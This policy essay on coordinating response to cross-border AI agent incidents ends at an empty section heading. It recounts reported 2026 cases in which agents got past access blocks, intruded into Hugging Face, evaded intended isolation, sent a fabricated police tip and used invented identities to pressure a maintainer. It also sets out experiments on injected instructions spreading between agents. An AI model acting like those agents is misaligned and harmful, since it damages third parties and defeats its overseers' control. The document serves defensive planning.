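# Designing a cross-border incident response protocol for agentic AI systems without a global commander

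## What a cross-border agent incident is, and why nobody commands the response

A cross-border agent incident happens when an AI agent causes harm, or breaks the limits that people set for it, and those who could stop it live under a different government from those it hurts. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. An agent repairing software, for example, will read the code, run it and log in to other services, often with nobody watching each step. Because many agents act online, their harms easily cross borders, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out. In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

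An event counts as an agent incident here whatever its cause. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. The US government defines incidents more narrowly. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term "control incident" in these practices applies only when the agent took significant actions that nobody had instructed. If an outsider planted instructions in a web page that the agent read, the resulting actions count as instructed and fall outside the category. This definition suits a developer investigating why its own model misbehaved, but it is much less useful in the first hours of an incident abroad, when the people examining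 the damage cannot tell whether the agent disobeyed, was hijacked or did exactly what a criminal asked.

### Who holds the logs and who can stop the agent

One agent usually depends on several companies, which may be in different countries. In the typical arrangement that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes, one company controls the model, a cloud company hosts the environment in which the agent runs, others offer the tools it calls, and the owner of the application supplies code and data. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's online service. Suppose a retailer in Brazil runs that agent with an American company's model, on servers in Ireland, and it overwhelms a Japanese firm's service. The retailer is the operator, the American company is the provider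 (it runs the model and can restrict it or switch it off), and the Japanese firm is an affected party.

| Party | What it can see and log | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (United States) | Each input to the model and each output, with time, session and account; nothing the agent does elsewhere | The account's access to the model, or the model itself |
| Cloud host (Ireland) | The rented machines and their network traffic | The machines |
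| Operator (Brazil) | The agent's goals, instructions and use of tools | The agent, and the credentials the operator gave it |
| Affected party (Japan) | Incoming requests, the accounts they come from, the damage | Traffic into its own systems, and nothing beyond them |

The top and bottom rows show the problem. The Japanese firm has a record of the traffic, but nothing in it identifies the provider, the session or the account. The provider has all three but doesn't know that one of its many customer sessions is taking down a service in Japan. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap. They note that investigators can already close it in a single case by combining platform records, infrastructure logs and legal process. But investigators can't do this quickly or many times over, because each case requires its own investigation and permissions and brings its own delays.

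The provider and the cloud host have the most power to stop an agent. In an AI emergency, a developer can restrict a model and a compute company can suspend access to the hardware, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Google restricted its own model over a comparatively minor problem in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people.

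The table simplifies real deployments. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to the operator's own machines. Many of the most revealing traces, such as a provider's internal logs, are closed to outsiders wherever the agent runs. If an operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, the top row of the table no longer applies. Even where there is a cloud host, its right to shut down a customer's service in an emergency may depend on their contract. NIST's general guidance on cyber incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends putting such powers in writing beforehand.

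### The stages of a response, and why a report is not one

The October practices divide incident handling into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, an organisation gives the agent no more access than the task needs and builds a quick way to shut it down. Detection means monitoring the model, the software around it and the network, and keeping the logs where the agent cannot reach them. To respond, staff save the evidence, stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke any credentials the agents obtained. During recovery, nobody may restart anything until they have checked that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Reporting continues throughout and includes telling the parties whose systems the agent compromised.

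These stages come from ordinary cybersecurity. Nelson and colleagues recall that the older life cycle dates from a time when incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished within a day or two; recovery now often takes weeks or months. Agents strain this life cycle further. After a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST concluded that conventional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to revise the guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, one difficulty participants raised is that an agent works through many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Those services may well be in another country.

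People easily confuse reporting with responding, partly because the same staff often do both. The slides from that workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate them by timing and direction. A report is a formal, one-way notice, typically from a company to an authority, sent within a fixed period after the event. A response happens in real time, with messages going in every direction, and its purpose is to contain the damage.

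Lawmakers have so far focused more on requiring incident reports than on coordinating the response. Zhang and colleagues list the reporting deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. New York's law allows 72 hours, and California's allows 24 where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports help regulators with oversight, but the Japanese firm still has nobody to call. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergencies, says that some US states require companies to report, but no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

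Shortening the deadlines would not fix this. The NIST slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Both warnings make sense if the early message is separate from the report. The early message would be a few openly incomplete lines that a responder sends because waiting for the analysis would do too much harm.

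### What a commander does, and what unified command changes

A single organisation usually deals with confusion by putting somebody in charge. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on how its engineers deal with outages, shows why with a fictional example. An engineer called Mary is deep in the technical problem as one data centre after another fails. Everyone involved is doing their job as they see it, but Malcolm, whom a colleague has called for help, installs his own fix without telling Mary, and the remaining servers restart and fail.

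In the second telling, a colleague, Sabrina, takes command. Rather than fixing anything herself, she hands out tasks, keeps a live document of what people know and have tried, and reminds helpers to put Mary's requests first and tell Mary about anything else they do. At six o'clock she hands the incident over to a sister office. Google requires the outgoing commander to stay on the line until the new one has firmly accepted. Most of the benefit comes from having only one team change the system and letting everybody find out what that team did. Authority is a convenient way to arrange this, but perhaps not the only one.

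Google borrowed the method from the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use. *Incident Commander*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), explains that when an incident stays within one jurisdiction, the responsible authority appoints a single commander who sets the objectives. If the incident crosses a boundary, the jurisdictions may still agree on one commander, or they can form a unified command. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, this arrangement has no single commander, and the agencies run the response through objectives they approve jointly. FEMA adds that each agency keeps authority over its own staff and resources while all of them work from one action plan.

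Unified command is the closest existing model for independent states. But the fire services and police forces that use it work under a common body of national law, and usually under a government that can break a deadlock or send more money. States lack both, so when two national responders fail to agree on an objective, no higher authority can decide for them.

### Why nobody holds that post between states

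A national responder, the body a state charges with handling such incidents, has no power to give orders outside that state. Under international law, as Just Security explains, states may not use agents to undermine another state's sovereignty, and a government that broke into foreign servers to stop a runaway agent could be accused of much the same thing. States arguably do have a duty, known as due diligence, to prevent or reduce harm that agents on their territory cause abroad. Ireland may therefore have to try to limit the harm that an agent on its territory causes in Japan, but Japan cannot order an Irish official to unplug a particular machine.

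No treaty puts anyone in charge of the response. Biometric Update sees a division of labour emerging in which the United Nations offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, and national governments make and enforce the rules. No central body enforces international law when a state breaks it. The Security Council could act, but rivalries among its members often paralyse it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks that globally binding rules to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are decades away at best. It thinks a formal international body for AI crises may become feasible one day, but that the practical start is rapid-response teams among allies who already share intelligence. That forecast is probably right, but it leaves nobody responsible for the hardest case, an incident that spans rival states.

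A government with authority over an AI provider can interrupt service worldwide, but it cannot command the whole response to an incident. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Biometric Update reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Such a shutdown is a clumsy tool, and the power to order one does not let Washington direct what a responder in Tokyo does with Japanese networks or control a model running on someone's own hardware in a third country.

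Some evidence suggests that responders can prepare together without a common superior. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes how Israeli and Jordanian responders coordinated their work in a simulated earthquake and developed a joint operating procedure for it. The precedent is encouraging but rather thin, because the exercise involved only two neighbours and earthquakes don't raise disputes about who caused them.

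### How national arrangements differ

China has fitted AI into an emergency system that it built for other disasters. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of every emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, containment and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies the same phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues propose measures across these phases for the most dangerous models, including a direct channel between developers and authorities in the first phase and blameless reviews in the last. They judge that China's present rules aim mainly at harmful content and ordinary security problems, and much less at catastrophe.

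The system can still act quickly within China. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails or production data if it misinterpreted an instruction.

In the United States, NIST writes guidance with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and CISA also receives reports of cyber incidents. The EU has its cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's AI Office, but member states keep their own emergency teams. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) acknowledges that these teams' abilities are uneven. Australia relies on the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of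 its signals intelligence agency. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom reported in *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) that the centre joined American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in issuing guidance on deploying agents securely.

The categories also differ between jurisdictions. China treats early warning as a separate phase, while the American practices spread reporting over all five stages. EU law sorts companies into model providers, system providers and deployers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses that responsibility for reducing a risk rarely rests with only one of them. A message that relies on the sender's national terms will therefore confuse the office that receives it.

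### The constraints and the parts of a protocol

A workable protocol must accept three constraints. First, there is no central authority, so each step must be one that some responder or company can already take under its own law. Second, attribution will be incomplete. Technical attribution may take hours or days, because it means finding the agent, account, model or host that is acting so that someone can stop it. Responsibility attribution, which settles who answers for the incident and whether anyone intended it, may never produce an agreed answer; Chatham House points to the contested accounts of COVID-19's origin. Third, much of the evidence will stay restricted, because private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, and their logs can contain customers' data or information a government wants to keep secret.

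The protocol has few parts. States agree in advance on triggers, the conditions under which a responder must or may send an alert, which is a first message that an incident may concern others. The alert goes to a point of contact, a named office that answers at all hours, and travels if possible over networks that cybersecurity teams already use. One responder acts as convenor, which means it organises the calls and keeps the incident record but gives no orders. The record is a shared log to which every responder adds signed entries, and no responder can delete another's. Each responder then chooses containment measures, such as revoking credentials or asking a provider to pause a model, under rules on how far to go before anyone knows the cause. The protocol also needs ways to share conclusions when the evidence cannot be shared, and incentives and drills that keep governments and companies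 reporting.

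## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about notice and response

In 2026 several AI companies and one government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had gone beyond their limits. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security firm, counts about 30 such accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half of the incidents reached somebody outside the company. Most coverage focused on what the agents did, but for a response protocol, who noticed, whom they told, how long they took and who could have stopped the agent matter more. The Medicare case provides the most evidence on these points, because in November an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament.

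### The Medicare portal, day by day

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of its tasks was to research public spending on medicines. The agent encountered a block on the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, but got past it and retrieved non-public files.

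Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which goes through the tabled documents. The last row comes from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Time since the row above | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am (still 18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | | |
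| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the access internally | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, though Australia's own monitoring missed it too |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 4 days | Services Australia |
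| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it | 4 days | Australian government |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 3 days | Australian government |

OpenAI's delay was 83 days by the Australian calendar. Many reports give 84 days, a figure that runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Another 12 days passed before Services Australia asked OpenAI any questions. OpenAI therefore caused about seven-eighths of the total delay, but the Australian part is in some ways more surprising, since the email was already in a government inbox.

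ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Even after those extra weeks, the email got the facts wrong, saying that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that by 28 September, when OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and statistics. Responders need to know about credentials before almost anything else, so that someone can revoke them before they are used to do more damage. A two-line notice in mid-August that marked the credentials "unknown" would have helped Services Australia more than five paragraphs in September.

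OpenAI now agrees. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

The Australian delay had a more mundane cause. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to an address that members of the public use to report flaws, and staff handled it like any other such report. They tested whether the flaw was real, with a weekend in between. On 14 September, Services Australia's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", which did not convey that an American company's agent had already been inside. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts were working on the incident by that night. A message sent directly to them on 10 September might have saved most of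 the first four days.

OpenAI had also offered a briefing in its first email. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with the company on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The prime minister made the breach public two days later.

Faster messages would not have shortened the first 54 days, because neither OpenAI nor Australian systems had detected the access. OpenAI found it only because an incident at Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. Cyprus Mail reported that the Australian government's investigation would examine why Australian systems had missed it. An alert on 12 August would have come far too late to stop the agent, but it would have let Services Australia close the security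 hole four weeks earlier, before someone with worse intentions could find it.

Later disclosures also cast doubt on ministers' first statements. On 24 September the deputy prime minister described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", Information Age reported. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at one of those sites, and that it was unclear whether Victoria's health department had meant to make all the retrieved data available. OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

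### Hugging Face and OpenAI, each with half the evidence

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the July intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could see that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model they used, or even whether the model ran at a provider or on private hardware.

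Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

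OpenAI had warnings before the incident. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about its research environment on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which was a near miss for everyone outside OpenAI. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the open internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

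After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that the intruder was a group of agents that OpenAI was running and could stop. On 19 July OpenAI's responders received a separate alert about the company's own infrastructure, and in response they began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's server names during its investigation. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

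This is the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe, and it closed within a day once each company mentioned a few identifiers. Neither had to hand over its full logs. The match also took some luck, because the alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate concerned its own systems and had no apparent connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's shutdown also came too late to contain this intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. By then Hugging Face had cut the intruders' network access, and many of the agents' runs had finished on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face defended itself without help from OpenAI, the only company that could have switched the agents off.

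When Hugging Face's analysts submitted the attack records to commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team switched to a downloadable model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Planners could easily overlook the risk of being blocked, so a national responder would benefit from testing such a model before an incident.

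The damage was modest. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content. He expects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. He is probably right, and between 16 and 20 July Hugging Face could not have ruled out that the model was Chinese. During those four days, the available evidence would not have contradicted a government that blamed a rival.

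Hugging Face's records support this chronology's dates for the intrusion, but the account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. The outside researchers did not examine OpenAI's response.

### A response within an hour in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reacted much faster when its own agents misbehaved. It had given them a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

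AISI then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its report on 4 August. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind and informed the users it had contacted. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

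The hour starts at the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI admits that it caught the agents after the fact, through its general security monitoring, and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

This case came closer than the others to a working cross-border response. A British agency was running American companies' models, which acted on an American platform. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI promptly brought in Britain's cyber authorities, GitHub, the model developers and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. That is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, several bodies in two countries coordinated without anyone commanding them all.

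AISI was the operator, controlled the machines and could read the agents' full transcripts, so it could contain the incident before it called anybody. The Japanese firm in the earlier example had none of these advantages.

### Anthropic's tests and a forgotten wiki

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Its models had reached real systems during security exercises because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. TechRadar explains that the test machines were connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* relays Anthropic's account that Claude therefore treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Responders who have never met should expect worse misunderstandings than two organisations that arranged a test together, so a first alert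 should state basic facts such as whether the affected machines are online.

The July disclosure was also incomplete. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and according to TechRadar this went undetected for 72 days, until late September. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Australia has to take this largely on trust because the company holds the transcripts.

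DseWiki is a German-language programming site that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous decade. From May onwards, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web made about 17,000 edits there under more than 3,700 self-chosen names. *The Crowd in the Machine* takes these figures from a reconstruction by an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, and cautions that the number of names is not the number of agents. The investigators could not determine whether the agents were in training or under evaluation.

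The harm to DseWiki was slight, but the case shows a weakness in any plan that relies on telling the affected party directly. Services Australia at least had a daily sweep, while a nearly abandoned website may have no security team or even anyone who reads its mail. A national responder might then be the only office that could receive a warning and act on it.

### How the delays compare

In the table, "discovery" means the moment when the organisation running the agents learned what they had done to the affected party.

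| Case | First to notice | First action to discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI | Up to 3 days | Within 7 days (GitHub) |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 11 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | 29 days |

In a more extreme case than the Medicare portal, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar.

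An alert system mainly shortens the times in the last column, which were already fairly short in two of the three cases. The longer delays came before discovery, and they depend on how well companies monitor their own agents. Alerts can help with this indirectly. The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare access. Evidence from one affected party can expose harm to another in a different country, which is a good reason to share it with responders who do not yet seem affected.

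Long delays also destroy evidence, because organisations typically keep audit logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar. Ninety days from the access to the Medicare portal was 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and five days before Services Australia asked its first question. An agency that kept its logs for 90 days would have had a week after the email to save its own record of the intrusion, and would have spent four days of that week checking whether the email was true.

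### Where the evidence runs out

Almost everything known about these responses comes from tests. The Mondaq commentary finds that none of the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed between 21 July and 4 August arose in ordinary commercial use, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also in training or evaluation. It is uncertain whether deployed agents would be easier or harder to deal with. OpenAI maintains that its commercial products' guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But a company that stops its own test loses little besides research time, while a provider stopping a deployed agent would have to cut off a paying customer, perhaps a hospital or a bank, on the word of a foreign office it may never have dealt with.

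The stakes in these incidents were low. The Medicare files held aggregate statistics that the government has since made public, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had to choose between letting an agent spread and shutting down an important service, so the incidents provide little evidence of how responders would make that choice.

They are also a skewed sample, because the delay can't be measured for an incident that nobody discovers. The totals vary widely with what people include. METR had documented 44 incidents by late August, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but its count includes agents that faked results. The TechRadar article's own tally is over 80. Neither number can be turned into a rate, because nobody has published the total number of agent runs behind it.

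The biggest gap in this evidence is how quickly responders can act across borders. The Medicare case involved one company and one government, and the agent had left the portal long before they spoke. The governments in these cases were also close allies. None of the cases required responders in several countries to agree on how to stop agents that were still active and spreading.

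## How an agent incident spreads and which measures can stop it

An agent incident can reach several countries in three ways, and a measure that stops one kind of incident may do nothing against another. The incident can spread from system to system when an affected agent passes stolen credentials, altered software or harmful instructions to another. One model can fail in many places at once because thousands of customers run the same version, with the same fault. Or a single agent can reach many targets, as the misconfigured price-monitoring agent would if it overwhelmed a hundred online services instead of one.

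Whom responders should call depends on how the incident spreads. If a single agent is doing all the damage, whoever controls its account can stop it everywhere. If a model is faulty, its provider can withdraw the faulty version, but cleaning up machines in Japan will not protect those in Brazil. If the incident spreads from system to system, no single party can stop it, because shutting down the first agent leaves every agent it has already affected still running, perhaps on other companies' models and in countries whose responders do not yet know about the incident.

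Early on, responders can only guess whether failures share a fault or are spreading, based on their timing and what the affected systems have in common. Failures that begin within minutes of each other, on the same model version and in organisations that have no dealings with one another, suggest a shared fault, while failures that follow a chain of shared files or accounts suggest spread. An incident can also combine the two patterns. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents exchanged messages, but they all ran on one company's systems, so OpenAI could have stopped them together.

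A fault can be very rare and still cause an incident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, gives a formula for the chance that at least one agent goes wrong. If each of M independent decisions has the same small chance p of going wrong, the result is 1 − (1 − p)^M. If p is one in a million and there are a million decisions, the result is 63%. But agents that share a prompt or a model version aren't independent, and Wu and colleagues note that their failures can cluster.

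### Experiments on spread between agents

Researchers showed in 2024 that harmful instructions could copy themselves from one agent to another. Wu and colleagues cite two examples. *Agent Smith* showed that an image placed in one agent's memory could spread through a simulated population of agents, and *Prompt Infection* showed the same with text. Both started with a deliberate attack on agents that exchanged messages directly. The 2026 experiments are closer to everyday use.

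Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent will carry on with harmful work that it would not have started. They wrote 20 scenarios about tasks such as paying refunds, releasing software and handling medical messages. Each model faced every scenario as a legitimate task, as an open request to do harm, and as a half-finished job that another agent had already steered towards harm. On the legitimate tasks, the four models in the main comparison did harm in at most 5% of cases. The rate rose to 10–90% with the open request, depending on the model, and to 40–95% with the inherited job. Every model did harm more often with the inherited job than with the open request.

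An agent's good record on clean tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in an outbreak. But the experiment was small. Each model attempted each version of a scenario only once, and the inherited jobs came from a model with weakened safeguards rather than from a real failure. The researchers also did not check whether the second agent would pass the harm on to a third.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked harmful content as it spread from one AI assistant to another. It simulated 36 small communities of 3 to 12 people, where each person had a personal assistant. The assistants had no direct contact and only read and wrote files that their users exchanged. One of these files carried instructions designed to spread. The harmful content reached an average of 38% of assistants with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models tested,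 and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In larger runs, with 30 assistants and three contaminated files, it reached between 60% and 100% of them. Assistants affected early on passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. The total still grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, because an assistant first had to come across a contaminated file. The most prolific 20% of affected assistants accounted for 69% of transmissions, while 53% passed it to no others. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files were read by the most others in its run. A responder with time to check only a few files should start with the most widely shared ones.

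Agents can also persuade one another. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading ideas in teams of six coding agents and in chains of up to ten brief meetings. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and some models resisted almost every idea. In the chains, when an idea told agents to perform an action, they passed it on in 55% of meetings if it was in their standing instructions and in 17% if it was in another file. An idea tends to keep spreading if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. That takes two meetings per agent at 55% and about six at 17%.

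Some of the ideas kept spreading just as well after losing most of their original content, so a filter that looks for the exact wording of the first case could miss later cases.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems fair. Their method of breeding persuasive ideas failed in a simulated social network, and they found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. The closest case to a real outbreak involved a message board that OpenAI's agents shared. Wu and colleagues caution that the public evidence does not show whether those agents learned of the board from one another or found it independently.

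### What a delay costs

If every affected system keeps producing new ones at a steady rate, the total grows exponentially:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the number of affected systems at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. If d is 6 hours, the number is 16 times as large after 24 hours and 4,096 times as large after 72 hours, the time that New York's law allows for a report. Ten affected systems would then have become 40,960.

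OpenAI's email went unread for 35½ hours. The agent in the Medicare portal was not spreading, but if it had been spreading at this pace, the damage would have multiplied by about 60 in that time.

The answer depends heavily on d, which nobody knows in the first hours. If the number doubles once a day, it grows only 8-fold in 72 hours. If it doubles every ten minutes, it grows 64-fold in a single hour, and the incident will be over before national responders have reached each other by phone. At such speeds, only automatic limits set beforehand can help. Participants in the May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's account of the findings, which NIST published as Internal Report 8621.

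### Why one country cannot stop the spread alone

Suppose an incident is spreading in two countries, and each affected system causes 1.5 new cases at home and 0.3 abroad.

| Source of the spread | New cases in country A | New cases in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected system in A | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Each affected system in B | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Epidemiologists call such a grid a next-generation matrix, and Wu and colleagues propose using it for agents. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which cases multiply from one generation to the next, once the split between the countries has settled. The spread grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Because the two countries are identical here, the eigenvalue is the total number of cases each system causes, 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8. If a generation takes about five hours, cases double roughly every six hours.

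If country A alone cuts the onward spread from its own systems by 80%, its row falls to 0.3 and 0.06. The eigenvalues are then the solutions of λ² − 1.8λ + 0.432 = 0, and the larger one is about 1.51. If both countries instead cut onward spread by 50%, every number in the grid halves and the larger eigenvalue falls to 0.9. If each country starts with ten cases, the two approaches lead to widely different results after five generations (a little over a day).

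| Action | Largest eigenvalue | New cases in A, fifth generation | New cases in B, fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts | 1.8 | 189 | 189 |
| A alone cuts by 80% | 1.5 | 20 | 83 |
| Both cut by 50% | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |

Country A's effort prevents a great many cases in both countries. But A's own new cases, which fell to six at first, are rising again because B keeps exporting cases to it. Even if A stopped all onward spread from its systems, the eigenvalue would still be 1.5, because B's domestic spread can sustain itself.

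A might prefer to protect itself with measures that prevent 80% of new cases within its borders, wherever they come from. This leaves the eigenvalue at 1.51. In the fifth generation, A would have only about 5 new cases and B would have 98. A would be much better off, but B would be worse off than under the other unilateral plan, and the incident would be no closer to ending.

Once A has cut its onward spread by 80%, B needs to cut its own by only about 35% to bring the eigenvalue below 1. Helping a weaker neighbour reach 35% would do more to end the incident than raising A's cut from 80% to 100%.

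Each number in the grid is the product of three factors: how often an affected agent passes something on, how long it stays active, and how likely the recipient is to adopt it. An agent that makes two contacts an hour for three hours, with a 30% chance of success each time, causes an average of 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 new cases. Responders can block contacts, stop agents sooner or make recipients more resistant. Halving any one factor halves the result, so stopping each agent after 1.5 hours would reduce 1.8 to 0.9.

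The model does not apply when there is no chain of transmission. It doesn't cover a shared fault, which can hit every customer in the first minute, or a single agent, whose damage depends on how fast it works. Even when an incident does spread, averages can mislead while there are only a few cases, because most affected agents may infect no others and one may infect twenty. Growth also slows as fewer new systems remain to be reached, and the linear growth in *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows that it may never be exponential. Wu and colleagues stress that the threshold has to be measured in a real deployment and can't be inferred from a test of one handover. Nobody has published such measurements for a live incident, so the values 1.5 and 0.3 are illustrations.

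### What each containment measure does

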